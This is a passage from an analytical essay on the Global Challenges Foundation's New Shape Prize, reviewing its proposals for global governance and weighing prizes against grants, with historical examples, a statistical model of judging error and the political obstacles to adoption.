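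5. If the proposal is popular enough, a "Ministry of Ideas" passes it to a "Parliament for Citizens". There, people vote directly or lend their vote on that issue to somebody they trust, a method known as liquid democracy.
6. The mayor of São Paulo receives the result. She can act on it in the city or take it to a Global Parliament of Mayors, which would deal mainly with measures that have the support of the mayors' own residents.
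7. A public website records whether officials have kept their promises.

The sixth step is the weak point because the mayor would have no duty to act. Zanganehpour expected that supporters would at first have to lobby for the best ideas. He hoped to test the method in special political zones and then build a movement around it. Eventually, the new institutions would replace the existing ones because people would find them cheaper and better. But cities depend on national laws and money for much of what they do, so a mayor who wanted to adopt a carbon system might still need the consent of the national government, which the platform was meant to bypass.

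The software of 2018 could do only part of this. For the discussion in step 3, the entry cited Pol.is, a working program that lets people vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike. Taiwan had used it in 2015 in a public consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber. For the drafting tool, the entry cited Zanganehpour's own company, Swae, but there is little public evidence of what its product could do when the jury met.

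*Swae for Cities*, an undated profile on MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website for social enterprises, describes a fairly simple procedure in which administrators set a measure of engagement and the proposals that score highest on it go to review. This resembles an online suggestion box, in which the administrators decide what counts as support and somebody else decides what happens next. The more ambitious parts did not exist. Language models could not yet draft or check a policy paper reliably, and nobody had a digital model of a city, let alone of the world, that could predict the effects of competing policies.

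The blockchain would solve less than Zanganehpour claimed. It makes a record hard to change, but some authority would still have to check that each person who registered was real and had registered only once. Estonia's digital residency, which Zanganehpour cited as similar technology, relies on the Estonian state to check applicants. A worldwide system would need the cooperation of many governments or a private body that everyone trusted. Zanganehpour also claimed that the new system would be 1,000 times faster and 1,000 times cheaper than present methods, but did not show the basis for either figure.

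He had better evidence for the value of deliberation. He cited citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands, whose members came to trust one another more and accepted results they had voted against. But each assembly had fewer than 200 members, who met in person over several months. It is uncertain whether millions of anonymous strangers on a website would behave the same way. Although the participants accepted the process, none of the assemblies' proposals became law. Voters in two Canadian provinces did not approve them by the required majorities, and the Dutch government declined to adopt the recommendation it received.

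Governments would have little reason to object to the first phase, because a website for opinions would have no power over them. They would have more reason to object to the later phases, in which Zanganehpour wanted to create "alternative forms of sovereignty" that would challenge the authority of states, and to have the internet recognised as a jurisdiction of its own. China already restricted what its citizens could read and write online, so it would hardly have allowed them to vote there on its foreign policy.

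### Four other finalists

Luca Rade, a student at Princeton University, proposed a club-based model of global governance. In economics, a club is a group whose members share a benefit they can deny to outsiders. The idea is a response to free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* attributes the failure of the Kyoto Protocol to free-riding. As first designed, the protocol would have covered 63 percent of the world's emissions in 1990, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth.

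Members of a climate club would agree to reduce emissions and would put a tariff on imports from countries that had not joined. A government outside the club would then join if the tariff cost it more than cutting its emissions. The club would need no world authority or change to the UN Charter, but it would need enough large economies at the start, because a tariff from a few small countries would put little pressure on others, and a large country left outside might retaliate with its own tariffs. The method also suits some risks better than others. A club can shut outsiders out of its market, but if it prevents a nuclear war, everyone benefits. Rade's plan to organise global governance through clubs therefore needed, in each field, a benefit that members could withhold from outsiders.

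Len Fisher, a scientist and writer at the University of Bristol, proposed an insurance scheme, and he recounts his part in the competition in *Global challenges* (2018). The Global Challenges Foundation's *Insurance-based Global Governance* (2018) summarises the proposal, in which member countries would pay premiums to a new institution that would insure them against the effects of global catastrophic risks. Insurance can also influence behaviour. If a country's premiums fell after it strengthened its flood defences or disease surveillance, its finance ministry would have a reason to support the work.

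An insurer survives because its customers seldom all suffer losses in the same year, but a global catastrophe would strike many members together and damage the economies that pay the premiums. It would also be hard to build a large enough fund. If countries paid in 0.1 percent of world output each year, they would need a century, leaving aside interest and growth, to save a tenth of one year's output. Szombatfalvy's own objection to the way insurers calculate risk applies here too. Fisher's institution could help countries recover from a severe drought or an epidemic, but its payouts might be useless after a nuclear war because there might be no survivors to receive them and no goods to buy.

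Paulo Magalhães, a Portuguese jurist, and five colleagues modeled their entry on condominium law. Each owner in a condominium has a private apartment, and all of them own the roof and stairs together. They share the upkeep, and no owner can damage the common parts just because they adjoin his apartment. Under the proposal, states would keep their territory, but the climate and the other natural systems that cross every border would legally become common property. The law now divides land, sea and airspace between states or leaves them open to all, and it has no good category for a stable climate, which belongs to no particular place.

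A legal category of this kind could give states a basis for charging those that damage the common systems and paying those that maintain them, for instance by preserving a forest. The team was well equipped to make the measurements this requires. According to *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, it included the Earth system scientist Will Steffen and Alessandro Galli of the Global Footprint Network, which calculates how much of nature's capacity each country uses. States would still have to agree on the charges. The owners of a building can sue a neighbour who refuses to pay, and the court can seize his property. No court has that power over a state, so the condominium would need either voluntary payment or the kind of enforcement that Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff proposed.

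John Bowley, an American attorney, rejected enforcement of that kind. He called his entry a simplified blockchain approach to "non-coercive, decentralized global governance". A blockchain is both, because people join it voluntarily and no central office keeps the records. States or other participants could use one to register promises and count votes, and each could check that nobody had altered the result.

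They could also enforce some promises automatically. A government might pay a deposit into the system and get it back when it met a target, under a program that no other government could stop. But the program would act on whatever information it received, so somebody would have to visit the power stations or count the warheads and enter the result. The governments involved would first have to agree on an inspector and let them in.

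## The case for an open prize

The finalists' proposals varied widely, as the foundation had wanted. Mats Andersson told WNYC that the aim was to "see what ideas there are and try to support them to become a reality". Szombatfalvy blamed governments' failure to act on their short-term national interests, but he had more faith in people at large. In the Global Challenges Foundation's launch announcement, he credited human ingenuity with eradicating diseases, reducing poverty and stabilising the hole in the ozone layer. He thought it could also produce a better way of making decisions if somebody channelled it.

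Andersson blamed short-sighted decisions in the public and private sectors. NDTV, which reported his remarks, pointed to short terms of office and the pursuit of quick gains in markets. Maria Ivanova hoped the contest would bring out new ideas and link them. After the judging, McCormack Speaks reported, she again stressed the role of individual citizens in global governance, which is a reason to let them enter.

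According to these remarks, an open call reaches people whom commissions and ministries do not, and a contest creates attention and a community even if nobody adopts an entry. People who defend prizes in general usually add that good ideas are scarce because nobody pays for them, and that a prize lets the sponsor pay for results instead of promises. The organisers left these last two points implicit, but their case is much weaker without them.

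### Why designs might be scarce

*Innovation inducement prizes*, a research review by Heidi Williams, sets out economists' standard explanation for why markets produce too few new ideas. One person's use of an idea doesn't reduce what is left for others, and it is often hard to stop people from using it without paying. The inventor therefore receives only part of the idea's value and has too little reason to work on it.

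The argument about scarcity applies to the design of world institutions at least as strongly as to machinery. Someone who devises a better formula for dividing seats among states can't patent it, as a company could patent a better refrigerator, and any government may copy the formula for free. Governments employ people who could write such a formula, but pay them to defend the national interest.

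A design for a world assembly cannot be patented, so a prize for one also avoids a problem that has weakened prizes elsewhere. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan studied several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts in London, which at first refused to reward patented inventions. She found that inventors whose products had a market usually took out patents and ignored the prizes.

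Whether prizes lead to more inventions is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what inventors would have done without them. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examines an unusually good case, the farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939, in which 15,032 inventions competed for 1,986 awards. The Society announced its prizes a year ahead, so the economists could compare the prizes on offer in each category with the entries and patents that followed.

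The Society may have favoured fields that were already advancing quickly. Between 1856 and 1872, however, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, and invention is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle by chance. In those years, each additional medal was associated with about 8 percent more patents in its category, and a doubling of the prize money with an increase of less than 1 percent. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents, but they did find one on entries, which rose by 12 percent for each additional medal and 7 percent for a doubling of the money.

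Inventors apparently valued the Society's approval more than its cash. The average prize covered only a third of the price of one machine, but a winner could advertise the award to farmers. Money can't have been the only attraction of the New Shape Prize either. Even if the foundation had paid out all 5 million dollars, the average would have been only about 1,850 dollars per entrant for designing a system of world government in 9,250 words.

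The prize drew 2,702 entries, which shows that many people will write such designs when a sponsor asks for them. But such designs may not have been scarce before the prize, since some entrants reworked older plans. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, for example, built on a 1950s proposal to revise the UN Charter.

### The choice between a prize and a grant

The foundation could have spent the same money on grants or on a commission of experts. Economists have no agreed rule for choosing between these methods, according to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a Rethink Priorities review for a large American grant-maker. The usual advice is to offer a prize when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. A grant-maker has to decide in advance who is most likely to succeed, then pay for effort that may be hard to monitor. A prize sponsor can let entrants decide whether to compete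 and which method to use.

Grants work better when nobody can define the goal beforehand, as in most basic research, or when people can't start work without money. Williams also describes Brian Wright's economic model, which compares prizes with patents. If the sponsor and the researchers both know what an invention will cost and be worth, a prize is better, because the public doesn't have to pay a monopoly price. If only the researchers know, patents may be better, because companies will drop projects they expect to have little value.

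On this reasoning the New Shape Prize was a borderline case. The foundation did not know who had the best ideas or what form they would take, which favours a prize. It could not know in advance what a design would be worth, and no patent system existed to sort the valuable ideas from the others. Its goal of binding decisions on global risks was clear in outline, but much less exact than those of the most famous prizes.

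### Who answers an open call

John Harrison, a poor clockmaker without formal education, is the standard example of an outsider who answered such a call. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward to anyone who could find a ship's longitude, its position east or west, and Harrison solved the problem with a clock accurate enough to keep time at sea. Astronomers were among the recognised authorities on the subject, and a ministry awarding a grant might never have considered him.

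Studies of modern contests offer some support for an open prize. Rethink Priorities describes a study by Jeppesen and Lakhani of 166 scientific problems on an online platform with more than 12,000 scientists. People were more likely to solve a problem if it was far from their field. Another study, of about 10,000 software contests, found that competitors made less effort when they had many rivals, but that having more competitors still produced better results on very uncertain problems.

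A larger field is more likely to include someone who can write an outstanding design. Suppose one person in a thousand could do so. A commission of twenty people chosen at random would have a 2 percent chance of including such a person, while a field of 2,702 would have a 93 percent chance. Commissions don't choose their members at random, though, and the sponsor gains only if the judges recognise the outstanding entry, which is difficult when nobody can try it out.

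The competition's finalists included outsiders such as a Princeton student, the head of a permaculture charity and a consultant on minerals. But two of the three winning entries came from people whom a conventional commission might well have invited: a team with a World Bank economist and a retired UN official, and the head of Britain's United Nations Association. Among the winners, only Zanganehpour, the founder of a software company, was the kind of unexpected inventor that an open prize is meant to find. An open call can widen the search for institutional designs as well as for clocks, but the selection panels and the jury mostly rewarded experience of the existing system.

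### Paying for results

The longitude prize that Parliament set up in 1714 is an example of paying for results. *Finding latitude in longitude* (Baker, 2014) lists three rewards: 10,000 pounds for a method accurate to one degree, or 60 geographical miles, 15,000 for 40 miles and 20,000 for 30 miles. Half the money was due when the commissioners agreed that the method made ships safer within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. The commissioners could also spend up to 2,000 pounds on trials of promising ideas, so an inventor could receive something like a grant before proving that a method worked.

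Even with such exact terms, Harrison was still in dispute with the commissioners over payment decades after they first met in 1737. Khan points out in *Inventing Prizes* (2015) that nobody officially won the prize. She adds that Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large sums for the same discovery without success, and that someone might have made it anyway for the profits. The Longitude Act is therefore a good example of how to define a result, but weak evidence that the prize money led to the discovery.

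The Ansari XPRIZE had an equally definite test. In 1996 its sponsors offered 10 million dollars for a privately financed spacecraft that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. According to XPRIZE's *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry*, 26 teams from seven countries spent more than 100 million dollars trying to win the prize. The team of spacecraft designer Burt Rutan won in October 2004. The sponsors paid the other 25 teams nothing, so the prize drew more than ten times as much investment as it cost them.

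The agricultural society in England also made its judges watch the machines at work. In 1877 it offered a gold medal at Liverpool for a machine to bind sheaves of corn. None of the entries worked well enough in the field, so the judges withheld the medal and awarded it a year later to an improved machine. A committee that read only the inventors' descriptions might have chosen a winner at Liverpool.

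A design can meet a prize's technical conditions and still fail to find users. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered 30 million dollars for an energy-efficient refrigerator, and Whirlpool met the technical conditions the next year. But most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 refrigerators by 1997, which protected the sponsors from paying for a good design that hardly anyone wanted. Sales fell short and, as Williams recounts, Whirlpool never received the prize.

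This claim depends more on a physical test than the other claims made for prizes. The foundation paid only for completed entries and owed nothing to the thousands of people who lost. But a completed entry only described an institution and predicted how governments would behave under its rules. Judges could check some of the arithmetic, such as the number of votes needed to pass a law, but they could not run a trial of a redesigned General Assembly. The prize also had no equivalent of the sales target, since the winners received their money whether or not any state or UN agency adopted their ideas.

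### Attention and a community

The foundation said at the launch that it hoped to start an urgent debate "at the highest levels". Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Prize Philanthropy* similarly lists wider awareness of an issue, new networks and additional funding among the benefits of prizes.

There is some evidence that contests bring people together. In 2005, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles. A study by Sigurdson, which Rethink Priorities summarises, covered more than 1,600 scientists and compared those who took part with similar researchers who did not. Over the following ten years, participants had 31 percent more distinct coauthors per year and worked more often with people from other disciplines.

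People can also form partnerships around a written proposal, without a vehicle to test. But entrants in the DARPA race had to work in teams for months, while anyone could write a New Shape entry alone. The Forum in Stockholm brought the finalists together, but most other entrants had no comparable occasion to meet. The online library that Carin Ism recommended there at least let people find others with similar interests. Whether a lasting community formed depends on what the working groups did after the Forum.

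The extra private spending that prizes attract is less likely to carry over to governance. Rethink Priorities estimates that large inducement prizes typically attract two to ten times their value in private spending, though it did not verify the underlying figures and suspects that researchers pay more attention to successful contests. Companies sponsor a space race because they want publicity or hope to sell the technology later, and neither reason applies strongly to a new voting system for the UN.

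A famous contest doesn't guarantee quick practical results, even in technology. XPRIZE credits its competition with a private space industry worth more than 2 billion dollars, but Evanoff noted in 2018 that Virgin Galactic, the company formed to use the winning design, had not flown a paying customer. It first flew one in 2023, 19 years after the award.

### Blueprints for a crisis

A design that governments reject today may still be useful later. Governments rarely rebuild institutions in quiet times, but in a crisis they may have to act within months, with no time to work out a design from scratch. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, writing that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Lopez-Claros and his colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared their new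 Charter with the European Union.

The planning of the UN offers some support. In September 1939, within two weeks of the outbreak of war in Europe, the Council on Foreign Relations offered to help the US State Department plan for the peace, though the United States was still neutral. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the project, the War and Peace Studies, whose members sent the government 682 memoranda by 1945. The State Department also built up its own planning staff under the economist Leo Pasvolsky, which drafted a charter for a world organisation in 1943. A later American draft became the main basis for talks among the great powers at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. When fifty states met in San Francisco the following April, they therefore had a detailed text to amend, and they completed the UN Charter in two months.

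Historians disagree about how much the Council's memoranda contributed. The example is also better evidence for grants than for prizes, because the Rockefeller Foundation paid a chosen group of experts. The experts worked with officials of a government that would soon have great influence over the peace, and they could study the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, as a kind of test. Prize entrants seldom have any of these advantages.

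Evanoff mentions a prize that is a closer parallel. In 2013 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, offered 100,000 euros for a plan for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union. Iain Mansfield, a British diplomat, won in 2014 with a proposal that included joining the European Free Trade Association, a small group of countries outside the Union. Two years later the British voted to leave, and their government suddenly needed a plan. Mansfield's proposal was already in print, but the government did not join the association, and politicians argued over the terms of departure for more than three years.

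## The objection that no jury can test a design for world institutions

A blueprint kept for a crisis is useful only if it would work, and the New Shape jury had no way to find out. Evanoff raised this objection soon after the awards, in an article that otherwise welcomed the growth of prizes. His argument runs as follows:

1. The goal of a prize should lie at the edge of what is possible. If it lies beyond the edge, nobody will reach it, and if it is too easy, reaching it means little.
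2. Choosing such a goal takes expert knowledge. Because experts have their limits, the sponsor also needs objective criteria for success.
3. Without such criteria, even first-rate judges will make mistakes about unfamiliar ideas that nobody has tried.
4. In an essay contest on governance, the judges have only their own opinions to go by.

He concluded that contests like the New Shape Prize "can often produce suspect results and misallocate awards".

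Evanoff did not say whether the competition's goal was at the edge of what is possible. In practice the foundation had two goals, one within that limit and one beyond it. It paid for a written model, and 2,702 entrants supplied one. But it wanted a system in which the major states accept binding decisions about the most serious dangers they share, which nobody has ever achieved.

The competition's record supports the third premise. The panels and the jury either missed or forgave hundredfold errors in Samarasinghe's revenue estimates, which simple arithmetic would have revealed. It is much harder to judge whether a permanent member of the Security Council would obey a court that ruled against it.

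The fourth premise is true, but it supports the objection less than it seems to. Examiners mark essays and editors choose manuscripts without an objective test, and their choices are better than a lottery. An objective test can also measure the wrong thing, as when a spacecraft reaches the required height but then carries no paying passengers for years. The damage from subjective judging depends on how large the judges' errors are compared with the real differences between entries.

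### What errors cost in a large field

A simple calculation shows the effect. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, because nobody has measured how accurately the New Shape jury judged.

Suppose the true quality of entries varies with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and the jury sees each entry's quality plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. Suppose also that quality and error are normally distributed and all entries are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1+*s*²), so the highest of 2,702 scores will on average be about 3.5√(1+*s*²) above the mean. On average, only a fraction 1/(1+*s*²) of that lead reflects quality, and the rest is luck. The expected true quality of the top-scored entry is therefore about 3.5/√(1+*s*²) above the mean.

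| Jury's error (*s*) | Expected quality of the top-scored entry | Entries better than one of that quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | None |
| 1 | About 2.5 | About 18 |
| 2 | About 1.6 | About 160 |

With *s* = 1, the errors are as large as the real differences, but the jury still picks a very good entry, though probably not the best. With *s* = 2, it picks one that is merely above average, but much better than a random draw, whose expected quality is zero.

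The calculation also means that a larger field helps only if the judging does not become much worse as entries increase. The best of 20 entries has an expected quality of about 1.9, so a sponsor who invited 20 designs and judged them perfectly would do better than one who received 2,702 and judged them with *s* = 2. Nobody judges perfectly, but judges with 20 designs to read can study each one for weeks, check the figures and question the author.

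The most important omission is the possibility that jurors make the same mistakes. Suppose nine jurors each have an error of *s* = 2 and the organisers average their scores. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the expected quality of the winner rises from 1.6 with one juror to 2.9 with nine. If the jurors share half of the variance in their errors, it rises only to just under 2, and if they share all of it, nine jurors do no better than one.

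Jurors might well share a taste for eloquence, and a fluent author can make a weak design sound complete in 9,250 words. They might also prefer familiar ideas, because an assembly that resembles an existing parliament is easier to imagine than one based on an unknown principle. Before the judging, Laetus in Praesens asked whether assessors with common biases and inhibitions would recognise a viable proposal or settle on the lowest common denominator. Entrants can make this worse by writing what they think the jury wants to read. Attracting more entrants doesn't correct these biases, because it also brings in more people who are good at pleasing juries.

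Quality in the model is also a single number measured against the average entry. But an institution can fail because of one bad part, such as a well-designed assembly's lack of reliable income, and the best of 2,702 designs may still be unworkable. A jury that only compares entries with each other can't discover this, whereas the judges at an agricultural show could withhold the medal if they saw every machine fail.

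### A narrower question about the euro

The Wolfson Economics Prize of 2012 shows how much a narrower question helps. In 2011, when many people feared that Greece would have to leave the euro, Simon Wolfson, chief executive of the British retailer Next, offered 250,000 pounds for a plan for leaving the currency. Policy Exchange, a London think tank, ran the contest. Entrants had to explain how to manage a departure in a way that would give the current members the soundest basis for growth and prosperity. They did not have to persuade any government to leave, whereas the need for acceptance by the major states caused the New Shape entrants the most trouble.

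The judges were also specialists. City A.M.'s *Panel named for £250,000 Wolfson prize* lists five economists, including Charles Goodhart, who had helped set interest rates at the Bank of England. Derek Scott, a former adviser to Tony Blair, chaired the panel. Because Policy Exchange had chosen the judges, Stephens joked in *40 Million Pennies for Your Thoughts* that the ideal entry would appeal to a centre-right think tank.

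The contest drew more than 400 entries. In April 2012 the judges named five finalists and questioned them about their plans. According to Credit Writedowns' *Shortlist on the Wolfson Economics Prize for eurozone contingency planning* (2012), the finalists had until 29 May to revise their entries, and each was guaranteed at least 10,000 pounds. In July the judges chose a team from the consultancy Capital Economics, led by its founder Roger Bootle. MercoPress' *“Leaving the Euro; a practical guide” wins the 2012 Wolfson Economics Prize* (2012) reports that the judges agreed unanimously that it offered the "most credible solution".

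Bootle's plan was concrete enough for others to examine step by step. Chu describes its timetable in *Eurozone exit plan wins Wolfson Economics Prize*. Officials would prepare in secret for a month, inform the country's partners no more than three days ahead and introduce a new currency overnight. One unit would at first equal one euro, but the government would let the currency fall. It would also convert its own debts into the new currency and probably repay only part of them. Bootle called the scheme "detailed and thorough, but not novel" in City A.M.'s *Bootle’s team wins £250,000 for Grexit plan*. The judges evidently valued credibility above originality, which was reasonable for an emergency plan but would have disappointed a sponsor looking for new ideas.

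Even with this narrower question, qualified readers disagreed widely. VoxEU's *EZ breakup contest*, written by an economist, attacked the prize as amateurish. In The Conversation's *Escaping the Eurozone*, Remy Davison marked the finalists' entries as if they were student essays.

| Finalist | Wolfson judges | VoxEU | The Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Bootle and team | Winner | The only essay worth reading in full | C– |
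| Jens Nordvig and Nick Firoozye | Finalist | Some useful points on law, weak on economics | B– |
| Catherine Dobbs | Finalist | Elementary errors in economics | D |
| Jonathan Tepper | Finalist | Vague and best skipped | E– |
| Neil Record | Finalist | No overall verdict | F |

Both critics disliked the whole contest and read the finalists' entries before the revisions, so the table somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Even so, they reversed the order of Bootle and Nordvig. The gap is widest for Dobbs, an engineer who wanted to turn every euro into a basket of two new currencies. The judges called her approach "original, insightful, elegant and persuasive", according to City A.M.'s *Wolfson Prize*, while VoxEU accused her of misunderstanding how interest rates relate to exchange rates. If economists disagree this much about a currency, there is little reason to expect a mixed jury to judge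 a world legislature more accurately.

VoxEU also found a mistake in the question, which asked about countries leaving the "Economic and Monetary Union". Every member of the European Union belongs to that, including those that never adopted the euro. Another of VoxEU's complaints was that the few economists who understood banking, contract law and currency crises well enough to plan an exit already had more work than they could take on, and would not write a long plan for a small chance of payment. Other prizes can miss experts for the same reason, even if they find outsiders.

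The award could not settle whether a country can leave the euro safely, and no government has tested Bootle's plan. Greece kept the euro, and six years after the award, *How to Leave the Euro* (2018) noted that no other member had left either. Bootle had said that the prize demonstrated "that it can be done". In the same year, Italian officials wrote a confidential assessment. According to Brookings' *Why Italy cannot exit the euro*, it shows that the economic and legal consequences would make an Italian exit practically impossible. Italy's economy is much larger than Greece's, so the two judgments do not quite contradict each other.

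A similar plan did become politically important in Italy. In October 2015 the economist Paolo Savona presented a "practical guide" to leaving the euro, with almost the same title as Bootle's. *How to exit the euro in a nutshell* (Gros, 2018) describes many of the same measures in Savona's plan: little warning to other governments, a change of currency over a weekend, conversion at one to one and a cut in the public debt. Hardly anyone noticed the plan until 2018, when a new coalition proposed Savona as economy minister. The head of state refused to accept such an opponent of the euro in that post, according to The Japan Times' *Italy's Plan B* (2018), and Savona received a lesser ministry. Neither account connects his plan with the Wolfson Prize, and the two economists could have arrived at the same standard measures separately. If there was a connection, Bootle's judges are unlikely to have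 intended the result, since the plan drew attention mainly as a reason to distrust Savona.

### What organisers can do about error

Defenders of the New Shape Prize can reply that more than one group judged the entries over several stages. The foundation also had the finalists questioned in person, chose three winners and planned to develop ideas after the awards. Each measure helps with a different kind of error.

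Judging in several stages lets a jury spend most of its time on the most promising entries. If a different group judges each stage, a later group may reject entries that the previous one overrated. It cannot reverse a mistaken rejection, because it never sees the rejected entries. In the New Shape Prize, one unsympathetic reading by an early panel was enough to eliminate an unusual design.

Other contests have tried to make the first reading fairer. In a later round of the Wolfson Prize, the judges were to read entries without the authors' names and then give the finalists several months to expand them, according to Policy Exchange's *Wolfson Economic Prize Guide for Entrants* (2016). The British think tank IPPR ran an economics prize in much the same way and asked its shortlisted entrants for essays of up to 20,000 words. Anonymity reduces the influence of a famous name, but eloquent writing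 can still sway the judges.

Questioning the authors can expose gaps that are hard to see in a polished text. If the New Shape jury worked for eight hours on 26 May 2018, it had about 34 minutes for each of the 14 finalists. In that time, jurors could ask how an army would be paid for but could not check the answer. The Wolfson finalists had eight weeks to answer the judges' questions in writing, which gave less of an advantage to people who think quickly or speak well.

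Choosing several winners gives a sponsor some protection against the jury's errors. In the illustration above, with *s* = 1, the top-scored entry has an expected quality of 2.5, while the best of the three top-scored entries has an expected quality of about 2.9. With *s* = 2, the figures are 1.6 and about 2.2. The New Shape winners also differed greatly from one another, so one mistaken assumption was unlikely to ruin all three. But the sponsor benefits only if somebody later finds out which of the three is best. Equal payments don't show which one that is, and development after the award does so only if it includes tests that a design can fail.

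A shared outlook can also pass from one contest to the next. City A.M.'s *City economist on shortlist for €100,000 prize for Brexit plan* reports that Bootle was one of the judges when the Institute of Economic Affairs held its competition for a plan to leave the European Union. His experience clearly qualified him, but it also meant that a man whose own plan had won for being credible and familiar now helped to decide what counted as credible.

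### Tests short of adoption

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a world government, because there is only one world. But a design for one contains many smaller claims, and people can test some of them before any state adopts the design.

The easiest test is calculation. For example, one can compare the voting rules of the Executive Council that Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff proposed with those of the Security Council. Suppose each member has an 80 percent chance of approving a proposal, independently of the others, and nobody abstains. The proposal would pass in today's Security Council 33 percent of the time, because all five permanent members must vote for it. In the new Council it would pass 92 percent of the time. If the most powerful members (the five permanent ones today, the eight most populous ones in the new Council) approved only half the time, the figures would be 3 and 34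 percent. So the new rules would make proposals much easier to pass, as Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff intended. However, real governments vote in blocs, and a great power that loses a vote may refuse to comply. A better test would apply the proposed rules to recorded votes from past decades, though governments would probably vote differently if the results were binding.

Simulation goes further by including the effects of a decision. The Adam Smith Institute's *Wolfson revisited*, a rival answer to the question about the euro, included model runs for five cases, such as a Greek exit, a Dutch exit and a fiscal union. Continuing with existing policy came out worst among the three options for the eurozone as a whole. Such results are useful because critics can change an assumption and see whether the ranking changes. But they are only as good as the model, and the one in Bootle's entry was decades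 out of date, according to VoxEU. Simulating world institutions is harder because the uncertainty is about what governments would do, which no model predicts reliably.

Negotiation exercises deal with governments' behaviour more directly. A sponsor could ask former diplomats to play China, the United States and several smaller states, give them a proposed charter and tell them to get the best result for their country. Within a few days they would probably find loopholes that no juror had noticed. The exercise would be a less reliable guide to whether the states would sign, since retired officials risk nothing by agreeing to a compromise that could end a serving minister's career.

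Citizens' panels can test public support, another condition in the New Shape Prize's rules. The organisers would choose people by lot, give them time to hear arguments for and against a design, and ask their opinion before and after. Climate CoLab's *2012 contest rules* provided for a simpler vote among the website's registered users, alongside expert judging. Such a vote shows what enthusiasts like. A panel chosen by lot would represent the public better, but it still couldn't show how people would react when a world body raised their taxes.

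History offers another partial test, though it is more useful for plans to leave the euro than for plans for world government. Many countries have changed currency, and *How to Leave the Euro* draws lessons from cases such as Latvia, which introduced a temporary rouble in 1992 before its permanent money was ready. Far fewer states have given up power to a common legislature. Failed attempts are also informative. Laetus in Praesens' *Global Challenge of the Global Challenge* (2016), an early commentary on the competition, suggested a checklist of what had not worked in the past and why. The foundation could have required every finalist to respond to such a list.

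Small pilots provide the strongest evidence, because people make real decisions and live with them. Benjamin Olken, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported such a trial in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010). In Indonesia, 49 villages had to choose projects, such as roads or wells, for a development programme to finance. Olken randomly assigned each village to choose either at a meeting of representatives or by a direct vote of the villagers. Because the assignment was random, he could attribute later differences to the procedure.

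Direct voting had little effect on which projects the villages chose, although there was some evidence that projects proposed by women went to poorer areas. But voting made villagers much more satisfied with the project. They also knew more about it, expected more benefit from it and were more willing to contribute. Someone reading descriptions of the two procedures might easily have predicted the opposite, that voting would change the projects but have little effect on opinions.

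The trial supports Zanganehpour's belief that people accept decisions more readily when they take part in them, but it took place in villages whose inhabitants knew one another and could see the new road. A national government also supplied the money and the rules. Such a pilot can compare procedures under an existing authority, but it can't show how to create an authority over states that do not want one.

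The three winning plans differ greatly in how testable they are. A city could try Zanganehpour's platform in some districts and compare them with the rest. A UN agency could hand over one of Samarasinghe's tasks in a few countries, keep it in others and compare the service. People could test the voting rules in the plan by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, and perhaps its method of choosing representatives, but not disarmament or the standing army. A sponsor who paid only for tested designs would therefore favour modest changes over the binding world authority that Szombatfalvy wanted, whatever their relative merits.

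## The political objections: scarce agreement and donors without a mandate

Even a design that passed every test would need governments to adopt it. Money spent on more designs may be wasted if powerful governments won't adopt them. If they might, a private donor's right to commission new public institutions is open to question.

### Many plans and little agreement

Abhijit Banerjee raised much of the first objection on WNYC while the competition was still open. He said that any attempt by the UN to make a country act may look like an affront to its sovereignty, so "countries get away with whatever they want to do". Governments sulk when they dislike a proposal, he said, and even a mildly unpopular idea is likely to stall. He exaggerated a little in saying that "lots of countries" have a veto, since only five have one in the Security Council. But many other UN negotiations, such as those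 on climate change, proceed by consensus, which lets a few determined governments hold up the rest.

None of these difficulties comes from a shortage of designs. Dahl's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* records further examples from speakers at the foundation's own Forum. One panel counted 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements and described them as voluntary, with no enforcement. Another complained that states did not carry out UN resolutions and recalled how little had come of the Commission on Global Governance.

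The Commission was a group of 28 public figures led by Ingvar Carlsson, a Swedish prime minister, and Shridath Ramphal, a former Secretary-General of the Commonwealth. In *Our Global Neighbourhood* (1995) they rejected world government and proposed changes they thought states could accept. They wanted to enlarge the Security Council, phase out the veto, create an Economic Security Council, and give the UN a small volunteer force. They also asked the General Assembly to call a world conference on governance in 1998.

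The conference never met, and the permanent members still have the veto. The Commission did support an international criminal court, which governments agreed to create in 1998, but UN lawyers had already drafted a statute for one in 1994. The Forum panel also noted that civil society now took a larger part in the UN's work. These are poor results for a group of such standing. The New Shape jury apparently had no member from China or Russia, whereas the Commission had a diplomat from each, as well as several former ministers. However, the Commission's members sat as individuals, and their signatures committed no government.

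### Edward Bok's offer

The closest precedent for the New Shape Prize is an American prize of the 1920s. In July 1923 Edward Bok, who had edited the *Ladies' Home Journal* for thirty years, offered 100,000 dollars for a practical plan by which the United States could work with other nations to keep the peace. The country was outside the League of Nations because the Senate had refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles. Bok made half the money conditional on consent to the winning plan.

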